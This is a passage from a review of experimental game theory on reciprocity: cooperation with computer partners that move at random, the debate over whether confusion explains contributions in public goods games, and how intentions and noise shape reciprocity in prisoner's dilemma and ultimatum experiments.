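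Cooperation collapses in stages. Once everyone gives generously, nobody meets a stingy partner, so there is little selection on how people would respond to one. Those responses drift until ambiguous reciprocators can invade, and these are then displaced by players who always return a little less than they received. Extending the relationship from 100 to 1,000 interactions barely helped. Cooperation did survive when Efferson and colleagues combined repeated meetings within groups with competition between groups. The resulting pattern of generous reciprocity inside the group and stingy reciprocity outside it matched what they found in an experiment in Papua New Guinea.

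This is a serious problem for the claim that repeated meetings alone made people generous. It doesn't affect the 27% calculation, which is about how to play against the existing mix of partners. A player who might be facing a reciprocator has the same reason not to defect, however reciprocators came to exist.

### When the player knows that the partner is random

All of these arguments depend on some chance that the partner will respond. If the player knows that the partner is tossing a coin, *m* is zero. The player has nothing left to learn, no reputation to build with this partner and no future cooperation to protect. A player who cares only about points should then defect in every round.

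A player who has been told that the partner is random may still not be certain of it. If the game lasts 200 rounds and the player sees even a 1% chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat, the earlier calculation shows that it is better to cooperate until the first defection than to defect from the start. A random partner will usually defect within two or three rounds, which rules out tit-for-tat and removes this reason to cooperate.

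An evolved habit of returning cooperation might persist even when people know their partner is random. In Delton and colleagues' model, simulated players cooperated even when they had classified a game as one-shot, because natural selection had acted on the average result over many uncertain encounters. If people have a similar disposition, it would explain why they keep cooperating, but it would not make cooperation the better choice in that game.

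## Do people reciprocate toward computers that cannot respond?

Delton and colleagues argue that natural selection favoured a disposition to cooperate with strangers because some strangers become lasting partners. If they are right, people may carry this disposition into games with partners who can't return anything. Computers are useful for testing this because an experimenter can fix all the computer's moves and ensure that nobody receives its winnings. Many people do cooperate with such computers, in some experiments almost as much as with other people. Researchers disagree about whether this is a form of reciprocity or a misunderstanding of the game's payoffs.

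### The same coin-tosser under two labels

Sakaiya, Shiraito and colleagues (2013), in *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions*, had 26 young adults play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a brain scanner. Each person played four sessions of 20 to 23 rounds, in random order, knowing only that a session could end at any point before round 30. In two sessions they knew they were playing a computer. In the other two they believed they were playing a person in another room, whose photograph they had seen. A program made the partner's moves in all four sessions. For each type of supposed partner, it chose each move at random with equal odds in one session and played tit-for-tat in the other.

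The participants knew whether each partner was labeled human or computer but not what strategy it followed, and their pay depended on their total points. When Sakaiya and colleagues questioned them afterward, all 26 said they had believed the human partner was real.

On average, participants cooperated in 43% of rounds with random partners and 74% with tit-for-tat partners. They cooperated in 53% of rounds with partners labeled as computers and 64% with partners labeled as humans. The effect of the label did not differ significantly between the two strategies, although an experiment with 26 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

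Always defecting earns the most against a coin-tosser, and a few rounds are usually enough to rule out tit-for-tat, so 43% is a lot of cooperation. The participants' answers to a later questionnaire suggest why they kept cooperating. For each session, Sakaiya and colleagues asked whether the partner had responded to the participant's choices:

| Partner | Said it responded | Said it did not |
|---|---|---|
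| Random computer | 21 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat computer | 15 | 11 |
| Random "human" | 12 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat "human" | 20 | 6 |

Twenty-one people thought the random computer had responded to them, while 15 thought so of the computer that copied their every move. The difference may be chance, but the participants clearly couldn't tell the two computers apart. They were right about the computer in 20 of 52 sessions, fewer than guessing would give on average. They did better with the supposed humans, and were right in 34 of 52.

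Sakaiya and colleagues call a correct answer "insight" and report that participants had more of it with tit-for-tat partners. A general tendency to say yes could produce the same result, because someone who said yes every time would be right about every tit-for-tat partner and wrong about every random one. About two thirds of all answers were yes.

Coin tosses can look like responses in a game this short. Suppose a player cooperates in half of the rounds and compares how often the coin-tosser cooperated after the player cooperated and after the player defected. The true difference is zero, but over 20 moves the observed difference has a standard deviation of about 0.22. It will exceed 0.25 in either direction in roughly a quarter of sessions, and a player looking for a pattern without keeping count could find one more often than that. In the random sessions, participants who believed that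 the partner had responded scored higher than those who didn't, so some of them may have mistaken a lucky run for a response to their own moves.

These beliefs can't easily explain why people cooperated less with computers, because more participants thought the random computer was responding to them than thought the random "human" was. This result also doesn't fit well with Rachlin's suggestion that people expect machines not to react to reward and punishment. If people do start with that expectation, 20 rounds of coin tosses were enough to overturn it.

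The brain scans and ratings suggest that the label changed how the game felt. When the partner was supposedly human, activity in the left amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was higher after joint cooperation than after defecting alone, while with computers it was lower. Participants also rated the supposed human's photograph from 0 to 100 before and after each session with that partner. Those with more amygdala activity tended to like the tit-for-tat partner better after playing (r = 0.41) and the random partner less (r = −0.42), but with 26 people the true correlations could be close to zero or as large as 0.7 in magnitude. Sakaiya and colleagues interpret the activity as the strength of people's feelings about being reciprocated or not.

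### Did the participants copy their partners?

The cooperation rates alone can't answer this. Copying a coin-tosser and tossing one's own coin both lead to cooperation about half the time.

The gap between 43% and 74% shows that the partner's moves affected the participants, since nothing else distinguished the two strategies. But the participants may not have been copying those moves. Suppose 40% of a group always cooperate, 34% play grim trigger and 26% always defect. None of them copies the partner's moves, yet the group would cooperate in 74% of rounds with a tit-for-tat partner and about 43% with a coin-tosser.

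The gap also doesn't show that people recognised which partner they had. Backhaus and Breitmoser's pooled data give the average rates at which experienced players cooperate after each outcome. Someone who opened with cooperation and then used those rates with every partner would cooperate about 81% of the time with tit-for-tat and 43% with a coin-tosser over 21 rounds. Joint cooperation tends to last with tit-for-tat because it returns each cooperative move, while a coin-tosser soon breaks it off.

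The same caution applies to the participants who judged the tit-for-tat "human" correctly. The 20 who said that this partner had responded cooperated in 87% of rounds, compared with 49% for the six who said it hadn't. Noticing the response may have led people to cooperate, or cooperating may have led them to believe that the partner was responding. People who cooperated nearly every time received cooperation nearly every time, as they would have from an unconditional cooperator, and may have assumed that they had earned it.

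Comparing each person's conditional reciprocity toward the random computer and toward the random "human" in the random sessions could show whether people reciprocate more when they think they are playing a person.

### Responsive partners that people take for random

People also fail to notice when a computer is responding to them. Eleven of the 26 participants in Sakaiya and colleagues' study thought the tit-for-tat computer had ignored them, and Oskamp's review of earlier experiments had found that people almost never noticed a program copying their moves.

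Taheri, Rotshtein and Beierholm (2018), in *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, had 53 young adults play six blocks of 13 to 17 rounds, half with another participant and half with a computer. The computer played tit-for-tat but made a random move 20% of the time to make the copying harder to spot. Half of those random moves would match the participant's last move anyway, so it copied about 90% of moves, a responsiveness of 0.8. It departed from tit-for-tat only once or twice in a typical block, but some participants still thought it was playing at random.

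Even so, people didn't treat the computer like a person. In some blocks, Taheri and colleagues randomly took money from the participants. The participants then cooperated more with each other, but not more with the computer.

Some older experiments used random partners to create a first impression. Smith, Vernon and Tarte (1975), in *Random Strategies and Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, gave 48 men and 48 women a simulated partner that cooperated at random in either 80% or 20% of the first ten rounds. For the next 50 rounds, the partner played a form of tit-for-tat that matched the participant's choice within the same round. Neither random partner responded to the participant's choices in the opening rounds, so any difference in how people treated the two during those rounds was a reaction to how generous they seemed.

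O'Grady's dissertation from the early 1970s, *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that women cooperated more with a partner whose moves did not depend on theirs, while men cooperated more with one whose moves did. Men also cooperated more with a supposed human than with a machine. Such a specific pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but group averages may hide opposite reactions to an unresponsive partner.

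### Giving money to computers

None of these experimenters told participants that the partner was random, so a participant who reciprocated might simply have been mistaken about the partner. Economists have ruled out this explanation in another game, the public goods game. Each member of a group divides some money between a private account and a common pot, and the experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it equally among the members. With the usual four players and a pot multiplied by 1.6, each unit a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so contributing nothing always earns the most, although everyone would be better off if all contributed.

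Researchers often study reciprocity in this game by having people fill in a table with what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Roughly half to two thirds of people enter larger amounts when the others give more. Researchers call these people conditional cooperators, and many have concluded that such people give up money for the sake of fairness.

If people reciprocate for social reasons, they should stop when the other players are computers. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, used computer groupmates to remove social motives from the game. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, then found that people divided into the same types with computers as with humans, including conditional cooperators, who match what others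 give. People who misunderstood how to earn the most also cooperated more. In a University of Oxford press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said that many conditional cooperators appear to think that being generous will make them money.

The early experiments that combined the table with computer groupmates had only 40 and 72 participants. In a much larger follow-up, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022), 845 people in Lausanne filled in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers. The instructions stated that each computer would contribute a random amount and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Before continuing, participants had to click a button confirming that they understood they were in a group with the computer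 only.

| | Human groupmates | Computer groupmates |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, as a share of the money available | 34% | 30% |
| People who gave more when the others gave more | 76% | 69% |
| People who never gave anything | 10% | 17% |

Someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would match what the humans gave and give the computers nothing. Only 7% of participants did this, while 65% conditionally cooperated with both.

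The game has a single round, so neither the human groupmates in one column nor the computers in the other could respond later. The columns differ in whether anyone else benefits and whether anyone chose the contributions, and these differences had a small effect.

For 64 people, the table already contained a zero in every box, so leaving it alone would have earned them the most. Even so, 70% of them changed it to give the computers something, and 58% did so conditionally. Filling in the table without thinking therefore isn't a good explanation for the contributions, although the stakes were low. The average contribution of 6 units to the computers cost a participant 3.6 units, or less than 0.20 Swiss francs.

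### The dispute over confusion

Burton-Chellew has argued in several papers that most of these people are confused about the payoffs. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) had 616 people play one round with computers that played at random, then nine rounds with people, and then one more with computers. In the first round, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the money.

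At the end, they asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should base their contribution on what the others contribute. The answer is no, because each unit contributed returns 0.4 to the player whatever the others do, but only 25% answered correctly. These are the shares of people who gave the computers something:

| | Answered correctly | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds with people | 69% | 86% |
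| After the rounds with people | 49% | 77% |

As the confusion account predicts, people who misunderstood the game contributed more often. But half of those who answered correctly had still given the computers something shortly before. Some may have understood the game and contributed for another reason. The question also misses some misunderstandings, since someone who believes that contributing everything always pays would also answer no.

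The change in how people played between the two computer rounds is better evidence of confusion. During the nine rounds with people, contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups where people saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups where they saw only each other's contributions. People who had seen their earnings also cut their contributions to the computers the most. Learning how the game pays can explain that cut, but disappointment with other people can't easily do so, because the computers were as random as before. Burton-Chellew and West make a similar case from 237 public goods games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

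Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave participants more training and required them to answer a quiz correctly before starting. Participants then contributed more with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioral types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that contributions to people reflect social preferences, and suggest that people contribute to computers mainly because of social norms.

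To check for confusion, Wang and colleagues asked participants how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had put in 30 units. No more than 4% got this wrong in either experiment. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74% of participants in the second experiment, after passing the quiz, failed the question from the 2016 study, which asks whether the best contribution depends on what the others give.

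Both results could be correct, because a participant may work out that zero is best when the others give 30 without seeing that it is best whatever they give. Strømland and colleagues add that some may imagine the others will see their contribution and respond to it in the same round. Some people may also understand the game but misread the 2016 question, because their earnings depend on what the others give even though their best choice doesn't. So 74% may be too high. And 4% is probably too low for participants in general, since about 40% of the 2,042 people in a study that Strømland and colleagues cite failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues'.

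Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues can't show that the extra training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. They also note that participants still contributed substantial amounts to the computers. Wang and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, maintain that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't settle how much confusion affected the experiments others have already run.

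Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested for confusion another way, by telling some participants which choices earn the most for the individual and for the group. This had no significant effect on contributions, and they conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain why people cooperate. Simple ignorance of the best choice does not easily explain their result. The result is easier to reconcile with Burton-Chellew and Guérin's findings if people learn more from watching their own earnings than from reading instructions.

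### Why copy a partner known to be random?

Both sides of the dispute find that people give money to computers, and confusion is only one possible reason. People may also be following a habit from ordinary life, imitating others for guidance, or acting under an illusion of control, which means behaving as if their choice could influence something that it can't. These explanations make different predictions about a player who knows that the partner moves at random:

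| Explanation | What the player should do | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the payoffs | Continue to match the partner | Learning how the game pays |
| Illusion of control | Continue to cooperate while the partner's move is unknown | Seeing the partner's move first |
| Imitation | Stop matching, since random moves offer no guidance | Learning that people chose the moves |
| Habit | Continue to reciprocate | Time to reflect, or experience with machines |

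Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that many people misread the public goods game as a stag hunt, in which the best choice depends on what the others do. Each row of the contribution table shows what the computers have given. A player who believed that matching was profitable would be sensible to match that amount, whether it came from a person or a random number generator.

*Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) reports an experiment in which online workers could contribute up to 40 cents in a one-round public goods game. Some knew that their groupmates were computers contributing at random. Among these, people who didn't know what the computers had contributed gave 23 cents on average, and people who did know gave 20, which wasn't a significant difference. An illusion of control can't explain why people still gave half of their money when the computers' contributions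 were already settled. It may have had more influence in Sakaiya and colleagues' repeated game, where most people believed that the random computer was responding to them.

In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (2022), Katuščák and Miklánek had 191 students in Prague fill in four contribution tables to find out how much of this behaviour is imitation. The groupmates were always real people who would receive their share of the pot, but the source of the groupmates' contributions varied. In the last version, students were asked to base their own contributions on the average of three unrelated random numbers instead of on their groupmates' contributions.

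| What the students based their contribution on | Extra contribution for each extra unit | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions that the groupmates had chosen | 0.50 | 58% |
| Contributions that three other people had chosen | 0.49 | 56% |
| Contributions that a computer had picked at random | 0.44 | 53% |
| Unrelated random numbers | 0.32 | 41% |

When a computer picked the contributions, people still matched them almost as closely, with the slope falling only from 0.49 to 0.44, so they weren't mainly looking to others for guidance. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about a tenth of conditional cooperation to imitation and about a quarter to a dislike of unequal earnings, which can't apply when the groupmates are computers with no earnings. They attribute the remaining almost two thirds, which people showed even toward meaningless numbers, to a mixture of confusion and anchoring,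 the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. In a separate comparison, this share was still 45% among people who had shown a strong understanding of the instructions.

The contribution table probably encourages this. People see a number and have to say how they would respond to it, and many seem to assume that the number must matter. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such prompt, so we can't assume that people playing 20 rounds against a coin-tossing computer would match its moves at the high rates found in these experiments.

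Habit is the hardest of the explanations to test, because it predicts nearly the same behaviour as confusion. In one version, people's quick reaction is to cooperate, and they become selfish when they reflect. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester tested this by making some participants decide within ten seconds and others wait at least that long. Those who had to hurry were not reliably more generous, whether their groupmates were humans or computers, and four further attempts with human groupmates also found no effect. Overall, participants gave about 20 cents to humans and 22 to computers. The timing results are evidence against a habit that reflection quickly overrides, but people could have a habit that they don't question even when given time.

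Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin mention another study in which people who agreed that they had treated computers "as if they were playing with humans" also cooperated with them more. Habit could explain this, but a confused player who thinks that every groupmate's contribution matters could also agree with that statement. The three researchers add that the usual interpretation of these experiments would still be in doubt if habit were the explanation. If a habit of cooperating can carry over to a game with a computer, it can also carry over to a single anonymous game with a stranger, and the money that people give there would no longer be good evidence that they want a fair outcome.

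## Does reciprocity depend on whether the partner meant it?

When people gave money to computers in the public goods game, nobody had chosen the computers' contributions or received the computers' share. Theories of reciprocity disagree about which of these differences from human partners should matter. Some researchers have tested this by keeping a real partner who gets paid, but letting dice or a bingo cage choose the partner's move. Reciprocity is then usually weaker, though some people still reciprocate. Repeated games are harder to interpret because a partner's intentions also help predict the partner's next move, so even a player who doesn't care about intentions has a reason to notice them.

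### Two families of theory

In intention-based theories, people return kindness and unkindness, and a move is kind only if someone chose it over a less kind one. In outcome-based theories, people care about how the points are divided, whatever caused the division.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, measures a person's kindness by comparing what they give with what they could have given. In a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a partner who expects the player to cooperate can give the player 3 points by cooperating or 0 by defecting. Rabin treats the midpoint, 1.5, as fair, subtracts it from the points given, and divides the difference by the full range of 3. Cooperating therefore has a kindness of (3 − 1.5)/3 = 1/2, and defecting has a kindness of (0 − 1.5)/3 = −1/2.

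In Rabin's model, a player's utility is

own points + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

If the partner's kindness is 1/2, a player who cooperates instead of defecting raises their own kindness from −1/2 to 1/2, which adds 1/2 to their utility, but gives up 2 points. Cooperating is therefore better if the stakes are small enough that each point is worth less than a quarter of a unit of utility. If the partner's kindness is −1/2, being kind in return lowers the player's utility, so the player defects at any stakes.

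Two such players may settle into joint cooperation or joint defection, depending on what they expect of each other. Simple altruism can't explain why a player would cooperate with a cooperator but defect against a defector. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points so that the partner gets 3 more. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up only 1 point, and the partner gets 4 more. An altruist who accepts the first exchange should also accept the second.

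Rabin also considers a partner who has no choice but to cooperate. The most and the least this partner could give are the same, so Rabin sets the kindness of the move to zero. The player defects because there is no kindness to return. A partner who moves by rolling a die has no choice either, so the prediction is the same. Rabin's model covers games in which both players move at once. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger later extended it to games in which players take turns.

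Fehr and Schmidt, whose 2006 survey covers both families of theory, proposed one of the best-known outcome-based theories in 1999. It holds that people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more, though no more strongly. If the partner has cooperated, defecting would gain the player 2 points but put the player 5 points ahead. A player who would give up at least 0.4 points to remove each point of that gap will cooperate. The calculation is the same if a die chose the partner's move, because the partner still keeps the points. In Bolton and Ockenfels's theory, people want a fair share of the total, and it also doesn't matter who or what chose the partner's move.

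Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine the two ideas by letting both the division of payoffs and the intention behind it count toward kindness. These are the predictions for a player whose partner has cooperated:

| What people care about | The partner chose to cooperate | A die chose cooperation for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Their own points | Defect | Defect |
| Intentions | Cooperate if the stakes are small | Defect |
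| Outcomes | Cooperate if the gap bothers them enough | The same as with a choosing partner |
| Both | Cooperate if the two concerns together are strong enough | Cooperate less often |

Neither family explains gifts to a computer that picks its moves at random and keeps no money. Such a partner shows no kindness that a player could return, and it has no earnings to compare with the player's.

### Ultimatum offers

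The ultimatum game is a simple way to study punishment. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, both get nothing, so turning down a low offer is a costly way to punish the proposer.

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, compared the smallest offers people would accept from different sources. People would accept less when they thought the offer came from a random device than from a proposer who would profit from it. A theory based only on outcomes predicts no difference.

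Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, point out two problems with Blount's experiment. People who faced human proposers had to decide as both proposer and responder before they learned their role, while people who faced the random device did not have to imagine being the proposer. In one treatment, the experimenters made the offers but led participants to believe that other people had made them, and some participants may have suspected this.

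An earlier study by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher avoids these problems because a person makes every offer. The proposer had to choose between two splits, one of which was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the 8–2 offer. When the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10 points, only 9% did. The offer was worth the same 2 points each time, but the alternative determined whether it was mean or generous.

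### Wages from an employer or a bingo cage

Experiments on rewards have produced less consistent results. Charness (1998), in *Attribution and Reciprocity in a Simulated Labor Market*, divided 122 Berkeley students into employers and workers, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In each round, a worker received a wage between 20 and 120 and then chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1. Higher effort raised the employer's earnings and lowered the worker's, so a worker who cared only about money would always choose 0.1.

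Depending on the session, the employer chose the wage, a ball from a bingo cage determined it, or the experimenter had assigned it in advance. The employer paid the wage in all three cases, and the workers knew where it had come from. These were the average effort levels:

| Wage | Employer chose | Bingo cage | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 59 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 60 or more | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

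Workers put in more effort for higher wages however the wage was set, which outcome-based theories can explain and Rabin's can't. But effort rose more steeply when employers chose the wage. Charness estimates that about a fifth of the link between wages and effort came from the employer's choice, or 38% excluding decisions to give minimum effort. The published version, *Attribution and Reciprocity in an Experimental Labor Market* (2004), concludes that both distribution and reciprocity play a major role.

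Most of the difference came from low wages. When an employer chose a wage below 40, workers gave more than the minimum effort in only 2 of 50 cases. When a wage that low came from the bingo cage or the experimenter, they did so in 17 of 66. High wages led to only slightly more effort when the employer had chosen them than when the employer had not.

Falk and colleagues suggest why the response to generosity was so small. Effort in this game earned the employer much more than it cost the worker, so a worker who simply wanted to increase their combined earnings would work hard no matter who set the wage. At the lowest wage, 20, any extra effort made the worker lose money for the round. Workers still made extra effort in 5 of the 22 cases where the bingo cage set that wage. Employers also couldn't take anything from workers, only pay them more or less, which may have made a high wage less obviously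 kind.

### Giving and taking by dice

Falk and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They recruited 112 students in Zurich and paired them for a single game in which each student started with 12 points. The first player could take up to 6 points from the second player or give up to 6, and the experimenter tripled any gift. The second player could then give points back or spend points to punish, with each point spent removing 3 from the first player. Rewards only moved points from one player to the other, so a wish to increase the players' combined total could not explain them.

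In 33 of the pairs, the first player chose a move. In the other 23, the experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of the second player to determine the first player's move. A biased die might itself seem unfair, so the researchers matched each move's probability to how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. They showed those frequencies to the second players in both groups.

Second players wrote down a response to every possible move before learning which one had occurred. On average, their responses changed the first player's points by these amounts:

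| First player's move | First player chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Took 6 | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Took 3 | −4.7 | −2.3 |
| Neither gave nor took | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Gave 3 | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Gave 6 | +6.6 | +1.4 |

A gift of 6 left the first player with 6 points and the second with 30, whether the first player chose the gift or it was set by dice. The second player's median reward to the first was 9 points when the gift was chosen and zero when it was set by dice. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 theory and Bolton and Ockenfels's theory predict the same response in both cases, so this is strong evidence against explaining reciprocity by outcomes alone.

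Intentions don't fully explain reciprocity either. When dice chose the first player's move, 39% of second players still consistently rewarded giving or punished taking, compared with 76% when a person chose. The average response to the dice was in the direction that outcome-based theories predict, but it was weak, and one of the two statistical tests was only marginally significant. Falk and colleagues conclude that a theory combining intentions and outcomes fits best. They have Falk and Fischbacher's own theory in mind, although the experiment would support any theory that gives weight to both.

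Because this design asks people for their responses in advance, it may make the effect of intention look somewhat larger than it is. People might get angry at a bad roll when they see it, but not when they are choosing a response to a roll that may never happen. If they react to a person's unfairness equally strongly in both situations, the design would underestimate only their reaction to the dice.

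The results also differ from those of Katuščák and Miklánek's public goods experiment, in which students matched their groupmates' contributions almost as closely when a computer had picked the amounts as when the groupmates had. The difference may be due to students misunderstanding the payoffs in the public goods game, whereas players in the Zurich game could easily see that returning points meant losing them.

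### Are punishments and rewards different?

*Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps* (Offerman, 2002) used a game in which either a first player or a random device made a choice that helped or hurt a second player. Intent made people 67% more likely to reciprocate a hurtful choice, but only 25% more likely to reciprocate a helpful one. *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* reached largely the same conclusion with a different method, after asking participants what they thought others expected them to do.

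Charness's results for low wages fit this pattern, but those of the Zurich experiment do not. There, replacing the first player's choice with dice reduced the average punishment for taking 6 points by 82% and the average reward for giving 6 by 79%. In Offerman's game, rewarding the other player increased the total payoff, as hard work did in Charness's. Falk and colleagues argue that this may have encouraged people to reward even unintended help. If so, the payoffs would partly explain why good intentions had a smaller effect than bad ones.

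Another objection is that the odds of Offerman's random device did not match those of human choices. People could have become angry at a device that often hurt them. But that anger would make intention seem less important for punishment, so it can't explain why Offerman found such a large effect of intention on punishment.

Offerman's explanation is that people interpret events in a self-serving way. They might, for example, take help as their due but blame harm on someone else. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) describes a related tendency. Players in an ultimatum game more often believed their partner was a human rather than a computer when the offer was unusually bad than when it was unusually good. People who don't know whether a partner is random may therefore look for someone to blame after a run of defections but accept a run of cooperation without thinking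 about who caused it.

### Why visible intentions help cooperation

In all the chance-move experiments, people had little or nothing to gain from the partner's later behaviour. In a repeated game they do have something to gain, and errors make that behaviour harder to judge. A defection might be deliberate, or it might be a failed attempt to cooperate.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer changed one intended move in eight to its opposite. After each round, another followed with probability 7/8. Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner either 3 or 8, depending on the session. One group saw both their partner's intended move and the actual move, a second saw only the actual move, and a third played without errors. The comparison covers 338 people at a Harvard laboratory, including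 some from the team's earlier experiments.

The rule for when cooperation pays, δ*rb* > *c*, explains why seeing intentions can help. If cooperation gives the partner 3 points, the partner's responsiveness must be above 2/(7/8 × 3), or about 0.76. A tit-for-tat partner who sees and copies the player's intended move has a responsiveness of 1, so cooperating pays. (Errors reduce the cost of trying to cooperate and the value of the partner's response in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same.)

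Now suppose the partner sees only actual moves. The partner sees cooperation 7/8 of the time when the player tries to cooperate and 1/8 of the time when the player tries to defect. The partner's responsiveness to the player's intentions therefore falls to 7/8 − 1/8 = 3/4, just below the threshold. The partner is as willing to reciprocate as before, but some deliberate defections now go unpunished and some attempts to cooperate bring retaliation.

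A harsher strategy doesn't solve the problem. If two grim-trigger players see only actual moves, each round has a 23% chance of an error that ends cooperation for good. Rand and colleagues report that when intentions are hidden and cooperation is worth 3 points to the partner, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by switching alone. When intentions are visible, players can punish every attempted defection and ignore every accident, so cooperation is also an equilibrium. When cooperation is worth 8 points to the partner, the threshold is only 0.29, and players can benefit from cooperating even if intentions are hidden.

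Participants played a series of these games with changing partners. Their cooperation rates in the last four games largely followed the theory:

| Value of cooperation to the partner | Intentions visible | Intentions hidden | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 8 points | 75% | 59% | 78% |

Showing people each other's intentions brought cooperation back to about the level seen without errors. The difference between 60% and 49% in the first row could easily be due to chance.

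### What players responded to

When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, people's next move matched the intention 82% of the time. They usually cooperated after a partner defected by accident and usually defected after a partner cooperated by accident.

Rand and colleagues also estimated that 77% of players in the 3-point version and 69% in the 8-point version used strategies that ignored actual moves. These figures include people who always defected or always cooperated, and so ignored intentions too. Just over half of the players in each version responded to intentions alone, mostly with forms of tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The estimates for individual strategies are rough because the two versions had only 44 and 40 players.

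Some people still responded to the partner's actual moves, but how they did so depended on the payoffs. In the 3-point version, about 15% used a punitive strategy, holding accidental defection against the partner but giving no credit for accidental cooperation. In the 8-point version, about 19% used a tolerant form of tit-for-tat, defecting only if the partner had both intended to defect and actually defected.

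Tolerance makes sense when cooperation is worth a lot, because a partner's accidental cooperation gives the player a chance to start cooperating. The punitive strategy is harder to explain. Rand and colleagues suggest that some players couldn't accept earning less than their partner, even by accident. Others may have worried that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. Players showed no sign of learning to ignore actual moves, perhaps because paying attention to them barely affected their earnings.

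When people can't see intentions, they seem to try to work them out. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play versions of the game with hidden intentions. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, participants kept cooperating in 63% to 77% of rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, which gives a well-meaning partner the benefit of the doubt but requires a longer memory than tit-for-tat. When intentions were visible, most people who cooperated used simpler strategies that depended on at most the previous round.

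### Caring about intentions or using them to predict

A player may respond to a partner's intentions out of feeling, such as gratitude for an attempt to help or anger at an attempt to harm. A player may also do so to earn more points, because a partner who tried to cooperate is more likely to cooperate again and will notice the player's response. Both reasons lead to the same behaviour in the noisy game. If a partner responds to intentions and ignores accidents, a player who cares only about points can do no better than to do the same. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show that anyone cared what their partner meant.

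In the Zurich experiment, the second player moves last and never plays the first player again. The first player's intentions therefore have no predictive value, and a selfish player would ignore them. Second players nevertheless respond very differently to moves chosen by a person and moves decided by dice, which must reflect a motive or a habit that has the same effect. Rand and colleagues think it may be a habit that people bring from repeated relationships, which is similar to how Delton and colleagues explain generosity to strangers.

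Fudenberg and colleagues examined whether social preferences, such as generosity, explain how people play repeated games. After the games, participants divided money with a stranger who could not respond, and answered questions about their attitudes. The team concluded that social preferences were not a key factor in who cooperated when cooperation was also profitable, and that patience with a partner's defections was mainly strategic. This evidence is indirect, since someone can be ungenerous to strangers and still care whether a partner meant to hurt them.

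If the incentive adds to the motive, people should pay more attention to intentions in repeated games than in single encounters, and the available comparisons suggest they do. *The Road to Hell* (Charness and Levine, 2004) reports a single-round experiment in which chance could change a wage after the employer had chosen it. Workers' rewards and punishments depended strongly on the employer's choice. But by Rand and colleagues' tally, 59% of workers rewarded a generous choice that turned out well, and only 28% rewarded one that turned out badly. In another single-round experiment, by Cushman and others, 37% of people responded only to outcomes, 47% responded to both outcomes and intentions, and nobody responded to intentions alone. These games differ from the noisy prisoner's dilemma in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

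How an error is described also affects how intentional it seems. In a follow-up with 96 online participants, Rand and colleagues described the same odds in two ways. Some participants read that a computer might change a player's choice, and others read that the player had chosen a lottery with a 7/8 chance of the cooperative payoffs and a 1/8 chance of the others. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the intentionality of a bad result after a cooperative choice at 2.3 in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

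An experimenter could separate the motive from the incentive within a repeated game by replacing the partner with a computer that displays its planned move before an error changes it. The plan would predict the computer's later moves without expressing any goodwill, so a player who responded to it as strongly as to a person's intention would probably be using it to predict. In the reverse test, the player would see a person's intended move, and dice would then choose all of that person's remaining moves. The intention would be useless for prediction, so a player who still rewarded it would have to care about it for its own sake.

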